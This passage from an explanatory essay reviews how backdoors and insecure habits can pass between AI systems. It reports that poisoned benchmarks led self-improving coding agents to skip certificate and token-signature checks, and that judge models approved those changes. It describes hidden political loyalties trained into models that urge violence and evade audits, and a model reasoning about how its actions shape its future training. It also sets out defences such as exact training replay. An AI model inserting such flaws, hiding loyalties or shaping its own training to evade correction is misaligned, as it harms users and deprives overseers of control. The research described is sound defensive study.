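If a program skips the certificate check, an attacker on the network can pose as the site and read or alter the data. In the poisoned benchmark, every test server had a self-signed certificate, one the server had issued to itself. Secure code did not connect and failed the test, so an agent could pass only by skipping the check. Skipping it can be legitimate, for instance on a company's internal servers, and the tests did not explicitly reward insecure code. A clean version of the benchmark was identical except that the servers had trusted certificates.

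Roesner and Kohno then gave the agents ten neutral tasks they had not practised on. The tasks involved ordinary public sites with valid certificates, so there was no reason to skip the check. Each agent solved every task three times, giving 30 solutions per run. The table lists the number of insecure solutions in each run.

| Agent | Language model | After the poisoned benchmark | After the clean benchmark |
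|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | gpt-oss-120b | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, altered prompt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 and 0 | No run |
| Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) | Qwen3.5-397B | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |
| SICA | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 (one run) | No run |
| Hyperagents | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 30 and 30 | 0 and 0 |

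The clean runs show that the poison caused the insecure code, although SICA with Sonnet 4.5 had no clean run for comparison. Neither SICA nor Hyperagents needed changes that would help the attacker, and both developed the harmful instruction within three generations.

The Darwin Gödel Machine resisted the attack in its original form. It was prompted to improve its general coding abilities instead of fixing problems specific to one benchmark, and in early trials it never built a tool that could carry the flaw. Roesner and Kohno therefore changed the prompt to encourage tools that produce reusable code, which a real attacker in their scenario could not have done. Even then, only one of three models proved vulnerable. With gpt-oss-120b, the agent in one of two runs built a tool that skipped the check by default, but it never used the tool. With Sonnet 4.5, the agent built one tool that searched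 for the missing certificates and another that skipped the check only on request.

The same model, Sonnet 4.5, wrote insecure code every time in the other two agents, so the surrounding software mattered as well as the model. In SICA, the model wrote an instruction to include a way to turn off the check "when needed", then turned it off in every solution.

SICA also has a review committee of three language-model judges, which approves each change. In the runs with Qwen, all three judges endorsed skipping the check and objected only to the change's complexity and lack of testing. In the run with Sonnet 4.5, the part of the agent that proposes changes described the instruction as a "security anti-pattern" and suggested limiting it. The committee asked only for simpler wording, and the instruction stayed.

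The flaw also appeared in larger programs where the connection was a minor detail, such as one that installs a software package. The corrupted agents skipped the check in 13 to 15 of 15 solutions when the task description mentioned HTTPS, and in 10 to 15 when only the address showed that the connection was secure. The original agents never skipped it. One corrupted Hyperagents version skipped the check even in a task named `secure_fetch`.

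A second poisoned benchmark taught agents not to verify the signatures on JSON Web Tokens, which programs use to confirm that data are authentic. The corrupted agents skipped this check in 43 of 48 solutions for the altered Darwin Gödel Machine, 35 for Hyperagents and 15 for SICA, while the original agents never skipped it.

In the attempt closest to Thompson's secret password, Roesner and Kohno tried to teach the altered Darwin Gödel Machine to add a backdoor that returned sensitive data in response to a keyword. This mostly failed, because the models tended to treat the keyword as a peculiarity of one program rather than a general practice to copy. Skipping a certificate check, by contrast, is a common shortcut that the models had already learned. So the experiments are much better evidence that a benchmark can spread insecure coding practices than that it can plant a secret backdoor.

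### Whether further practice removes the flaw

Roesner and Kohno next let one corrupted version of each agent continue to improve itself on four different benchmarks. One was CWEval, which tests whether code is both correct and secure; they added a task involving certificate checks. Another was a "decontamination" benchmark that resembled the poisoned one but penalised insecure code. The table shows how many of 30 neutral solutions were insecure afterwards.

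| Benchmark for further practice | Altered Darwin Gödel Machine | SICA | Hyperagents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoned | 29 | 30 | 29 |
| Clean | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| CWEval with the added task | 27 | 30 | 30 |
| Decontamination | 8 | 0 | 0 |

The clean benchmark made no real difference. A program that skips the certificate check works normally when the certificate is valid, so an agent that kept the harmful instruction scored as well as one that dropped it.

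The failure of CWEval is more surprising. The added task asked for a program that fetches data from an address supplied later, so its description didn't mention HTTPS. Without that cue, the agents often ignored the harmful instruction or tool and passed about half the time, which gave them little reason to remove it. They still skipped the check on the neutral tasks, where the addresses began with `https`. A defender using a general security benchmark could therefore see the score improve somewhat while the flaw remained.

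The decontamination benchmark worked because its designers knew exactly what the poison was. Hyperagents deleted the harmful instruction, while SICA kept it only for tasks that explicitly involve self-signed certificates. The altered Darwin Gödel Machine built a second, secure tool but kept the insecure one and sometimes still used it.

Preventing such flaws may be easier than removing them. In a further experiment with Qwen, Roesner and Kohno added a security reviewer to SICA's committee and told it to veto unsafe changes. The reviewer approved the first harmful change on the grounds that the tests required it, and half of the neutral solutions were then insecure. In the next generation it objected, and all the solutions were secure. Roesner and Kohno suggest a veto that ignores benchmark scores. They also note that ordinary code-analysis tools would easily find a flaw this blatant.

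### The difference from Thompson's compiler

The corrupted agents fill all four roles in Thompson's attack: they write code as their normal work, recognise tasks that involve HTTPS, add the flaw to the solution, and edit the next version of themselves. They recognise targets more flexibly than Thompson's compiler did, because a language model can apply an instruction to programs it has never seen, however they are written.

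But the harmful instruction reaches the next version in a much simpler way. Each new agent starts as an edited copy of the old one, so the instruction remains unless an edit removes it. Thompson deleted his rules from the source code, and the compiler put them back. Roesner and Kohno did not test whether an agent would restore a deleted instruction. An agent probably would not do so without the poisoned benchmark, because the original agents used the same models and wrote secure code. A developer could delete the instruction or return to the original agent.

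The contamination was also in readable instructions and tools, while the weights stayed clean. Whether an agent acquired the flaw depended on the flaw itself, the benchmark, the model and the agent's own prompt. But once an agent had acquired it, practice on the clean benchmark or CWEval never removed it.

A closer counterpart to Thompson's compiler would be a model with a backdoor in its weights that activates when the model writes training code. The model would tamper with that code, for example by changing the loss calculation, so that the next model learns the same backdoor. Restoring the original code after training would not remove the backdoor from the new model's weights, and the new model could tamper with the training code for its own successor.

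Nobody appears to have demonstrated this whole cycle, and copying the backdoor would be harder than it was for Thompson. His backdoor contained its own text and could copy it exactly, whereas a model's backdoor is spread over weights that the model normally cannot read. The model would have to train the behaviour into a new network, perhaps with examples of its own output, and the copy might be imperfect. The tampered code would also have to exist at least while training ran, so developers who kept and reviewed a record of the code could find it.

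### Hidden loyalties

Someone could also give a model a hidden loyalty, so that it secretly promotes the interests of a particular person or organisation, the principal. *Secretly loyal AIs*, a forum post, distinguishes this from a model that merely drops its restrictions when it reads a password. A loyal model might judge for itself when and how to help its principal, so a defender could not rely on finding one trigger or one harmful response.

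*Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) cites Davidson and colleagues' argument that hidden loyalties to institutional leaders are a key risk factor for AI-assisted coups. Governments and AI developers already use AI in national security and in developing new models. If many copies of a model do this work, a single hidden loyalty could influence all of it.

*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?*, another forum post, argues that an attacker would most likely tell an automated AI researcher to build a secret loyalty into a model, and that the loyalty would have to resist later training to be useful. The post also predicts that several states will have secret insider access to leading AI companies by the time those companies automate their research. If that happened, a secretly loyal model could help produce its successor.

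*Secretly loyal AIs* describes Claude Opus 4 as too limited for a hidden loyalty to be worth an attacker's effort. The progress from Opus 4 to Mythos Preview on Anthropic's training-code test suggests that this assessment is out of date, at least for attackers interested in AI research.

Some behaviour might pass to later models without any attacker. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* argues that the standards developers set for today's models will strongly influence the behaviour of much more capable ones. The paper is about behaviour that developers choose openly, but they could also pass on a hidden loyalty if they reused a model's outputs without knowing the model had one.

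Lamerton and Roger built what they describe as the first test models with narrow hidden loyalties. They fine-tuned three sizes of the language model Qwen-2.5 to favour one politician. If a user held extreme views that would benefit this politician, the model encouraged the user to act on them, even violently. The training data also contained conversations in which the user held no such views, or held views that favoured someone else, and the model refused.

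All three models showed the loyalty in about 70% of new conversations that met the condition. They showed it in at most 2.5% of conversations that involved the right politician but didn't meet the condition, and in at most 1 of 100 with a different politician. An ordinary backdoor with a fixed trigger was much easier to plant. It worked nearly every time after fewer than 1,000 training examples, whereas the full training set for the loyalty had about 60,000 conversations.

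The researchers then tried to detect the loyalty by prompting the models, without looking at their weights. Five methods failed to detect it when the auditor did not know which politician the model favoured, even if the auditor knew what kind of conversation activated the loyalty. When the auditor knew the politician, direct questions revealed the loyalty in up to 5 of 30 answers. In models trained on a mixture with more harmless data, the best result was 1 of 30.

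*How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs?* argues that there are few enough plausible principals to search. An auditor could therefore test a model for loyalty to each of them. Lamerton and Roger's results suggest that this could work if the auditor asked about each candidate many times, but that a few questions about each would often miss the loyalty.

Checking the training data was more effective. Lamerton and Roger had another language model rate 100 random conversations from each training set by how worrying they were. The ratings identified poisoned examples even when they made up only about 3% of the data, although the ratings were less precise at such low levels. This suggests that a loyalty passed on through openly biased conversations would be fairly easy to catch if someone checked the data. It provides little evidence about whether a loyalty passed on through training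 code or subliminal learning would be caught.

A system can also favour someone even if nobody planted a loyalty in it. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* cites the model Grok 4, which looked up Elon Musk's opinions before answering some political questions in July 2025. Its developer, xAI, which Musk founded, said this was unintended and resulted from the model's knowledge of its own origin.

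Lamerton and Roger planted the loyalties directly and did not test whether a loyal model would pass its loyalty to a successor. Nobody appears to have shown a model passing on any other hidden loyalty either. A useful experiment would let a loyal model write the training code or data for a new one, and then test the new model with the same conversations.

### Reasoning about future training

*GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) describes tests of a language model at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation. In its written reasoning, GLM-5.3 occasionally considered that developers might train on its answers, and that a bad action now could make similar actions more likely later. The researchers had not tried to produce such reasoning, and the test tasks did not mention training or future models. GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting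 goals it believed its developers wanted, but Højmark and Newman warn that the same reasoning could help a model preserve bad goals. Their best guess is that it grew out of a habit of reasoning about how to earn rewards during reinforcement learning, in which developers reward a model for good results. The report does not show that GLM-5.3 changed any later model. Højmark and Newman urge developers to look for such reasoning throughout training and to disclose it when they find it.

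## Repeating the training run to check the weights

Rebuilding a program from source and comparing the bytes shows whether its binary matches its source code. The closest counterpart for a neural network is exact replay, which means running the complete training recipe again, with the same seeds and data order, and comparing the new weights with the published ones bit for bit. If an attacker edited the published weights or trained the model on undeclared data, the two files will differ.

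Replaying a training run exactly and comparing the resulting weights does not require anyone to understand them, so it avoids the problems of scanning a model for triggers. However, a rerun usually produces different weights even when nobody has tampered with the original run.

### Why an honest rerun gives different weights

Rounding makes the result of a sum depend on the order of its steps, as it did with machine-learning compilers, and the effect can be large. In double precision, a common 64-bit format, neighbouring numbers just above 10¹⁶ are 2 apart. The computer cannot store 10¹⁶ + 1, so it rounds this sum to 10¹⁶:

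```
(1 + 10^16) − 10^16 = 0
1 + (10^16 − 10^16) = 1
```

Developers train most large models on graphics processing units (GPUs), which divide a sum among many small processors and combine the partial results. For example, the true sum of 10¹⁶, 1, −10¹⁶ and 1 is 2, but adding them one after another gives 1. If one processor adds the first two numbers and another adds the last two, rounding removes both 1s and the total is 0. If one processor adds the two large numbers and another adds the two small ones, the total is 2.

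Numbers in training seldom differ this much in size, so the discrepancy is usually in the last few digits. But each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so small discrepancies can grow. According to *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026), two runs that differ only in such effects end with meaningfully different models.

The order of the additions can change even between two runs on the same machine. *DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) explains how this happens in attention, the part of a language model that relates each token to the others. When a GPU calculates the gradient for attention, hundreds of its processors each add an amount to a shared total. In the fastest method, each processor adds its amount as soon as it finishes, so the order depends on timing.

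The type and number of GPUs can also change the result. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, got identical results from repeated runs on one type of GPU but different models from different types, even with the same software, seed and settings. Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *CertiSum*, split a language model across four GPUs instead of two, and some of its predictions changed before they had trained it. The split changed 18 times as many predictions with MXFP4, a compact format of about 4 bits per number, as with a common 16-bit format. Formats that make training cheaper can therefore make exact replay harder.

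### Making the arithmetic repeatable

The simplest remedy is to fix the order of the additions. FlashAttention-3, a widely used program for calculating attention, has a deterministic mode in which processors wait to add their results in a set order. Qiang and colleagues found that this reduces the speed of the gradient calculation by up to 37.9%. They rearranged the work so that fewer processors had to wait, which made the calculation up to 1.28 times as fast as in the standard deterministic mode.

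Large developers have their own reasons to want repeatable training, such as finding bugs. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), a technical report from DeepSeek, describes software that makes both training and running the model deterministic, with very little loss of speed. Rhyner and colleagues cite an overhead of 2% for NVIDIA's Megatron Core, which produces the same weights each time if the hardware and the division of work stay the same.

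An outside verifier will often have different equipment. Hatta (2026), in *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft*, notes that PyTorch, a common training framework, generally does not guarantee bit-identical results across versions or types of chip. Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues (2026), in *OPEN-1B*, list several causes of mismatches besides the order of addition. Some programs calculate a × b + c with one rounding and others with two. Apple's GPUs replace numbers extremely close to zero with zero, while NVIDIA's normally keep them. Different makers' random-number generators also give different sequences from the same seed.

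Gensyn, the company where Donaghy and colleagues work, has a software library called RepOps that sets one rule for each of these cases, so ordinary processors, NVIDIA GPUs and Apple GPUs all produce the same bits. An early version, described in *Verde* (2025), worked only on single GPUs. Gensyn has since used RepOps to train a language model, Open-1B, on 48 GPUs. The order of the model's training data also doesn't depend on the number of GPUs, so a verifier can replay a step of the run on a single GPU.

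Rhyner and colleagues make the order irrelevant by calculating exact sums. Numbers in MXFP4 have so few digits that every product in a sum is a whole multiple of some small unit. GPUs normally add these products in a 32-bit format, which can hold every whole multiple up to 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million units. If a sum adds the products aₖbₖ, measured in these units, the condition is

|a₁b₁| + |a₂b₂| + … < 2²⁴

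No partial sum can then exceed the limit, so the GPU never has to round one, whatever order it adds the numbers in. In a test on ordinary web text, at least 99.2% of the results met this condition. The software checks for it with little computation and uses a slower exact method where the check fails or would rarely succeed. After 200 training steps, an 8-billion-weight model had identical weights on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs.

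Srivastava and colleagues instead allow the two machines' calculations to differ slightly, then remove the differences by rounding. The trainer and the auditor both calculate with 64-bit numbers and round the output of each layer to 32 bits, which usually gives the same result. This fails when the unrounded numbers are on opposite sides of a rounding boundary, as 2.4999 and 2.5001 are when rounding to whole numbers. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded numbers near a boundary, and the auditor rounds them the same way. With this method, three types of NVIDIA GPU produced identical weights for an image classifier and for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The auditor had to correct only about 20 to 25 numbers per training step, but the trainer couldn't know in advance which ones, so the compressed log still took up 18 to 96 MB per step.

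| Method | When the weights are identical | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Megatron Core | Repeated runs on the same equipment | 2% more time |
| CertiSum | Different numbers of GPUs, AMD and NVIDIA | 11.8% to 60.5% more time per step on larger inputs |
| RepOps, in Open-1B | Ordinary processors, NVIDIA and Apple GPUs | 5.2 to 6.8 times as long |
| Logged rounding | Three types of NVIDIA GPU | 1.2 to 1.4 times as long for the trainer, 1.3 to 1.7 for the auditor |

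These figures are not directly comparable because each project used a different baseline. They do show that repeating a run now adds little overhead on one's own machines, but still adds much more on someone else's.

### Checking part of a run

A full replay costs at least as much as the original training, so researchers have also looked for cheaper checks. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposed that trainers sign a cryptographic record of the data and settings, which lets others check all or part of the run later. Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021), in *Proof-of-Learning*, developed a method that tolerates small numerical differences:

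1. The trainer saves the weights at regular intervals, called checkpoints, and records which data came between them.
2. The verifier picks some of the intervals, for instance those in which the weights changed most.
3. For each one, the verifier starts from the earlier checkpoint and repeats the training steps.
4. The verifier accepts the interval if the new weights are close enough to the trainer's next checkpoint.

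*Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (Fang, Jia and colleagues, 2022) showed that false records can pass this check with a fraction of the computation that honest training takes, partly because the verifier has to tolerate hardware noise.

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a scheme for checking whether a model was trained on the declared data. The trainer calculates the random seed from a hash of the entire dataset and a small number of the trainer's choice. The seed determines the starting weights and the order of the data. If a dishonest trainer later altered even one bit of the declared data, the seed would change and give a completely different order, which would no longer fit the checkpoints. This makes it very hard to invent a false dataset to match a finished model.

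Their second test uses the fact that a model is unusually good at predicting text it has just seen. For a document d they calculate

memorisation = average loss on unseen documents − loss on d

If the average loss on unseen documents is 3.2 and the loss on document d is 3.0, the score is 0.2. The score should jump at the first checkpoint after the model trained on d. If it doesn't, the trainer may have skipped the document or made up the checkpoint. Choi and colleagues tried this on a version of GPT-2 and found that testing 1% of the documents was enough to expose made-up checkpoints. The new tests would add about 1.3% to the computation needed for the original run.

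The memorisation test can't find undeclared data, because the verifier doesn't know which documents to test. To find such data, Choi and colleagues repeat suspicious training intervals, as in proof-of-learning. They could detect an interval to which they had secretly added 5% of data from a different source. But they acknowledge that a few extra documents or a small change to the weights would escape their checks, and that either could plant a backdoor. This gap is serious because 250 poisoned documents were enough to do so in Souly and colleagues' experiments.

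Later partial checks have the same difficulty. *PoTS* (2025) looks specifically for backdoors by repeating one training step for a few selected layers, starting with the last. This saves work because, within a single step, the correct update for one layer doesn't depend on whether the other layers change. The verifier still has to accept small differences due to hardware. *SciCheck* (2026) repeats short stretches of training and uses statistics to judge whether the rest looks like an honest run. This is a reasonable way to catch a trainer who did not do the work, but a backdoored run could look almost exactly like an honest one.

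When auditors can replay training exactly, they don't have to allow for numerical differences between their weights and the originals, but they can still miss tampering if they check only a sample of the steps. Open-1B's training took 80,957 steps. If someone had swapped in altered weights between two of them, auditors who repeated a random 1% of the steps would have had only a 1% chance of checking the step that would reveal the swap. They would have to repeat every step to be certain of finding it.

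Gensyn therefore wants many volunteers to check individual steps until they have covered the whole run. It has published a hash for every step, which anyone can compare with the result of their own replay. If a volunteer reports a mismatch, others can easily confirm it by repeating that step. But a volunteer could falsely report a match, so at least one honest person has to check each step.

Srivastava and colleagues instead propose that an auditor repeat the whole run, with both parties storing hashes of their checkpoints in a tree that makes them quick to compare. If the final hashes differ, the parties compare hashes from the middle of the run, then from the middle of the half in which the disagreement began, and so on. With 100,000 checkpoints, they would need at most 17 comparisons to find where they first disagreed. A judge then has to repeat only that small part of the run.

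In principle, a trainer could instead supply a cryptographic proof that it had followed the recipe, so nobody would have to repeat the training run. Srivastava and colleagues cite a 2024 system that took 22 minutes to prove a single training step on 16 images for a network with 10 million weights. Their own method took about 6 seconds for a similar step.

### What exact replay catches and misses

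Exact replay tests only correspondence, so it reveals some of the attacks described earlier and misses others.

| What happened | Does exact replay reveal it? |
|---|---|
| Someone edited the weights after training | Yes |
| The trainer secretly added, removed or reordered data | Yes |
| The trainer used a tampered loss calculation | Yes, if the verifier uses a clean copy of the code |
| The declared data contain poisoned documents | No |
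| A teacher model passed on a trait through the declared data | No |
| The declared architecture contains a trigger detector | No |
| Both runs use the same compromised library | No |
| A machine-learning compiler added a backdoor after training | No, because the weights are unchanged |

An audit helps most against attackers who rely on secrecy during training, because they now have to leave any poison in the declared data. An auditor can be certain which 400 billion tokens went into Open-1B, but nobody can read them all or predict everything a model will learn from them. Donaghy and colleagues therefore go too far when they say that an audit makes it certain which biases may be present in a model.

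Logged rounding leaves the trainer a little freedom, because the auditor copies some of the trainer's rounding decisions. A dishonest trainer could try different combinations of these decisions and keep the model it liked best. Srivastava and colleagues argue that the trainer could not use this to insert a backdoor of its choice, since all of the candidate models would come from the correct data and settings, but they consider the question open.

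A mismatch doesn't prove an attack either. The trainer may have forgotten to record a setting or the version of a library, as happened with Fedora's build of GCC. A sensible first step is for the trainer to repeat part of the run on the original equipment. Gensyn had to do this because engineering problems interrupted its run several times. After each restart from an earlier checkpoint, it compared the hashes of the repeated steps with those from the original steps.

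### A second training stack

If both runs use the same compromised library, they will produce the same compromised weights. Diverse double-compiling (DDC) solves this problem for compilers by keeping the source code the same and changing the compiler, and the same idea can work for training. The recipe corresponds to the source code, and the training stack (the framework, numerical libraries, compilers, drivers and chips) corresponds to the compiler. The strict counterpart of DDC's trusted compiler is therefore a second training stack that runs the same recipe.

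Comparing a model bit for bit with a second model trained on different data or with a different seed would not show whether either has a backdoor. Their weights would differ even if both were clean, just as two independently written compilers have different binaries.

DDC needs two compilations because compilers choose different instructions. Training stacks don't have to differ in this way, so the procedure would be simpler. If two stacks follow exactly the same arithmetic, a single run on each should give the same weights. The software in each stack could still contain an ordinary trusting-trust attack, but testers could check for one by applying DDC to the compilers that built that software.

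Like a compiler's source code in DDC, the recipe must specify everything that affects the output, so it would have to include the arithmetic as well as the data and settings. If it does not fix the order of additions, two untampered stacks may produce different weights. With exact sums, a second team could write its own software without copying the first team's order of additions, because each sum has only one correctly rounded answer.

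Existing experiments provide only a partial check. Rhyner and colleagues got matching results on AMD and NVIDIA GPUs, which have different designs and supporting software. A backdoor in one manufacturer's libraries would probably have caused a mismatch if it had been active during those 200 steps. But both runs used CertiSum's own code, so a flaw in that code could have affected them equally. Open-1B's audit works on several types of chip, but it always uses RepOps, which Gensyn describes as proprietary. For a stricter test, a second team would need to write a replacement for RepOps from a public specification and check whether it produces the same hashes.

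The second stack could be much slower than the first, just as a trusted compiler can be slow. If checkpoints were published, testers could share the work, running the second stack on ordinary processors one step at a time. To escape detection, an attacker would have to make the same malicious change in both stacks.

### A clean line of descent

People can read a bootstrap seed such as hex0, but a neural network starts from a file of random numbers, which nobody can usefully read. However, anyone can regenerate the file if the trainer publishes the random seed and the formula. Open-1B's random seed, for example, is 42.

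Regenerating the file matters because an attacker who supplied the starting weights directly could hide a secret pattern in them, like the one in the random Fourier features. This is almost impossible when the weights come from a standard generator and a published seed. Choi and colleagues' rule, which ties the seed to the data, also makes it hard to choose a harmful data order in advance.

The finished model would have a clean lineage if no untrusted model supplied data, labels or code at any point in its training from these random weights. Any teacher model that wrote training data would need a clean lineage too, as would any model that helped train the teacher, scored answers during reinforcement learning or wrote part of the training software. This would block both routes by which a backdoor could pass from one model to the next, generated data and generated code. It would also protect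 against subliminal learning, which filtering the data does not reliably prevent.

Hatta proposes keeping such a record for AI systems that improve themselves. A signed log that nobody could alter later would include every checkpoint, every change a system made to its training code and every dataset it generated or selected for its own use. Hatta also requires each modified system to remain reproducible, a research goal that no existing design has been shown to meet.

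Open-1B's training was largely, but not entirely, free of influence from earlier models. Gensyn trained it from random weights on public collections of web pages, code and mathematical texts, and no teacher model wrote answers for it. But earlier projects had used trained classifiers to decide which web pages to include. One of these classifiers scored pages for educational value, and Gensyn kept only about a quarter of that collection. A classifier that selects documents has less influence than a teacher model that writes them, but a compromised classifier could still favour poisoned pages. Recent web pages and code may also contain unlabelled text written by language models. A preference hidden in such text would probably have little effect, since Tang and colleagues found only weak transfer between unrelated models, but openly harmful content could still affect Open-1B.

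Keeping models from writing code may be even harder. Rhyner and colleagues used Claude Code to help write and speed up CertiSum, then reviewed the code it produced. A strict rule would forbid this or require Claude to have a clean record too. A more practical rule would treat the code as untrusted until people had read it, which they can do for a numerical library but not for billions of weights.

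A perfectly clean line of models removes only what a model could inherit from earlier ones. A person could still slip poisoned documents into the training data.

### Which models anyone can replay

Most developers publish too little for an outsider to try to repeat the training run. The makers of DeepSeek and Qwen release weights but not the full training data, and companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic release neither for their leading models. Donaghy and colleagues name four model families whose developers publish the weights, data and recipe: OLMo, Apertus, Marin and Pythia. With enough computing power, someone could use these records to train a very similar model, but not to reproduce the exact weights.

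Published records can also contain mistakes. Replaying the stated recipe exactly would have revealed the error in the starting weights of the two Pythia models that Tang and colleagues had to retrain.

Donaghy and colleagues describe Open-1B as the first open language model whose training outsiders can check exactly, step by step. Gensyn has released the data, the training code, a checkpoint from every hundredth step and a program for repeating any step. The model has 1.6 billion weights. It averaged 25.4 on a group of standard tests, compared with 31.9 for OLMo 2 1B, a similar-sized model trained on ten times as much text. Gensyn could afford only the shorter training partly because RepOps was slow.

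The original run used 48 NVIDIA H100 GPUs for 27.8 days, or about 32,000 GPU-hours. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, repeating it would cost about $96,000. A single H100 at the same speed would need more than three and a half years for the whole run, but only about 20 minutes for a typical step. A university or a group of volunteers could therefore check all of Open-1B.

Repeating a training run is harder for leading models because their runs are vastly larger. Hatta considers it unrealistic, at 2026 prices, to demand full reproducibility of a model with a trillion weights, and suggests starting with small models and sampled checks. Choi and colleagues point out that a government that repeated every training run would need as much computing power as all AI developers combined. A developer whose training was deterministic could still replay selected parts of its own runs at modest cost.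 To do the same, outsiders would need access to data and checkpoints that the leading companies treat as trade secrets.

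## Could an independently trained model play the second compiler?

A suspect model can be checked against a second model that a different team trains for the same task, with its own starting weights, data and code. The second model resembles the second compiler in diverse double-compiling (DDC), but it cannot show that the suspect is clean. DDC depends on two honest builds producing identical bytes, whereas honest training runs with different seeds produce models that behave differently. An independently trained model can still help to limit the damage that a backdoor does.

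### Why two honest models disagree

DDC works because a compiler's source code determines its output, whichever compiler built it. Training data and settings don't fix a model's answers in this way. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour, Heller and colleagues call a training process underspecified if it can produce many models that score equally well on the usual tests but behave differently elsewhere. They trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, changing only the random starting weights. They also fine-tuned 30 copies of BiT, a larger model that other researchers had trained on a much bigger collection of pictures. The table shows how often two copies gave different labels to the same picture. The ImageNet pictures are similar to those used in training, while the ObjectNet pictures show everyday objects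 from unusual angles and in unusual places.

| Model | Disagreement on ImageNet | Disagreement on ObjectNet |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 16.0% | 50.9% |
| BiT | 6.4% | 25.3% |

The copies of BiT disagreed less, but they all started from the same pretrained weights, so they don't count as independently trained here.

Normal testing can miss such differences. D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten models to detect eye disease, again varying only the random start. Two of them were almost equally confident in their diagnoses on pictures from the four camera types used in training, but not on pictures from a fifth. In another experiment, language models that were about equally good at judging whether two sentences mean the same thing varied widely in how strongly they linked professions to gender. A tester who expected clean models to behave alike could easily have mistaken either difference for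 tampering.

Later studies also found disagreement between models. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) measured ambiguity, the share of inputs on which models of similar accuracy give conflicting answers, and found values of up to about 50%. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-token probabilities of language models trained with different seeds. During training, the models first became more alike and then grew apart. Larger models slowly converged again, but smaller ones never did. The models also agreed less on rare tokens than on common ones, which makes a trigger harder to find by comparing models, since an attacker will usually choose rare text.

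*PolyPythias* (2025) trained language models of five sizes with ten seeds each and found that training was largely stable, with some exceptions. This is more reassuring, but models with similar overall performance can still often disagree on individual inputs, and a backdoor affects only a few inputs.

A mismatch between two independently trained models is normal, whereas a mismatch in DDC means that something has gone wrong, even if it is only a missing compiler setting.

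### The odds of finding a trigger by comparison

Since the weights will differ anyway, testers have to compare what the two models do. Suppose that one prompt in a billion contains the trigger, and that the testers give both models n random prompts. The chance that at least one prompt contains the trigger is

1 − (1 − 10⁻⁹)ⁿ

If a trigger occurs on average once in a billion prompts, testers who try a million prompts have about a 0.001 chance of finding it. They would need about 3 billion prompts for a 95% chance. If they try a million and find no trigger, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, only triggers that occur more often than about three times in a million prompts. Safety engineers know this problem well. *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, by the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli, argues that testing cannot establish the extremely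 low failure rates that life-critical software needs.

The testers also have to distinguish the trigger's effect from ordinary disagreements. If two clean models disagree on 16% of inputs, as the copies of ResNet-50 did, a million prompts will produce about 160,000 ordinary disagreements. The expected number caused by the backdoor is 0.001. Language models might disagree more or less often, depending on what counts as the same answer. But even if they disagreed on only one prompt in 10,000, the testers would still have 100 disagreements to investigate, almost certainly none of them caused by the backdoor.

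Testers can improve these odds by choosing prompts from areas that an attacker might target. For instance, a few prompts with Linux kernel code would have exposed Mada's models. But testers could not find a trigger that contains a digital signature, whichever prompts they chose.

DDC doesn't need to search for the backdoor's trigger because it compares compiler files, and Thompson's extra code is in the file whether or not anyone compiles the login command. A comparison of two models' behaviour would have to cover every prompt anyone might type.

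### Running both models and comparing their answers

A user could instead run both models all the time and investigate whenever they disagree. The user wouldn't have to find the trigger, because the attacker would eventually supply it. Engineers have long used this method with ordinary software. Knight and Leveson's *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* describes two separately written programs that control the slats and flaps of the Airbus A310. If their outputs stay too far apart, the system disconnects and the crew uses backup procedures. In a Swedish railway system, the signals turn red if two programs disagree.

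Both systems have a safe response to disagreement, and their programs nearly always agree. If two image classifiers disagreed on 16% of pictures, somebody would have to decide each of those cases. Running a second model of similar size also roughly doubles the computation. Comparing two models might be acceptable for loan applications, where there are only two possible answers and a bank's staff can review the disputed cases. It is much less practical for essays or programs, because two models without backdoors will hardly ever write them in the same words.

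McDanel proposes a comparison that tolerates different wording. Several models each write a program for the same request, and each program then gets a score based on how surprising the other models find it:

score = average of −log(probability of each token)

The average is over all tokens in the program and all the other models. The user takes the program with the lowest score. If one model has inserted malicious code, the other models should assign that code a low probability, which raises the program's score.

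Averaging the score over a whole program can hide a short piece of malicious code. Suppose the other models give normal code an average score of 0.5 per token, and five malicious tokens a score of 8 each. In a program of 50 tokens, the malicious code raises the average from 0.5 to 1.25, which is easy to notice. In a program of 1,000 tokens, it raises the average only to about 0.54, and two honest programs could easily differ by more than that. McDanel acknowledges that the malicious part has to be fairly large compared with the whole program, and presents no experiment. The method would probably also have trouble detecting malicious code that resembles a common bad habit. Skipping a certificate check, as Roesner and Kohno's corrupted agents did, takes only a few tokens, and other models have been trained on many examples of it.

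### Voting among models trained on separate data

Voting can give a mathematical guarantee if the attacker can tamper with only a limited number of training examples. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) uses a hash function to assign each training example to one of k groups, trains one classifier on each group, and takes the most common answer. The assignment depends only on the example, so a poisoned example affects only one group and can change at most one vote.

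For each input, this gives a certificate, the number of poisoned examples that the result is guaranteed to withstand:

certificate = (votes for the winner − votes for the runner-up − t) / 2, rounded down

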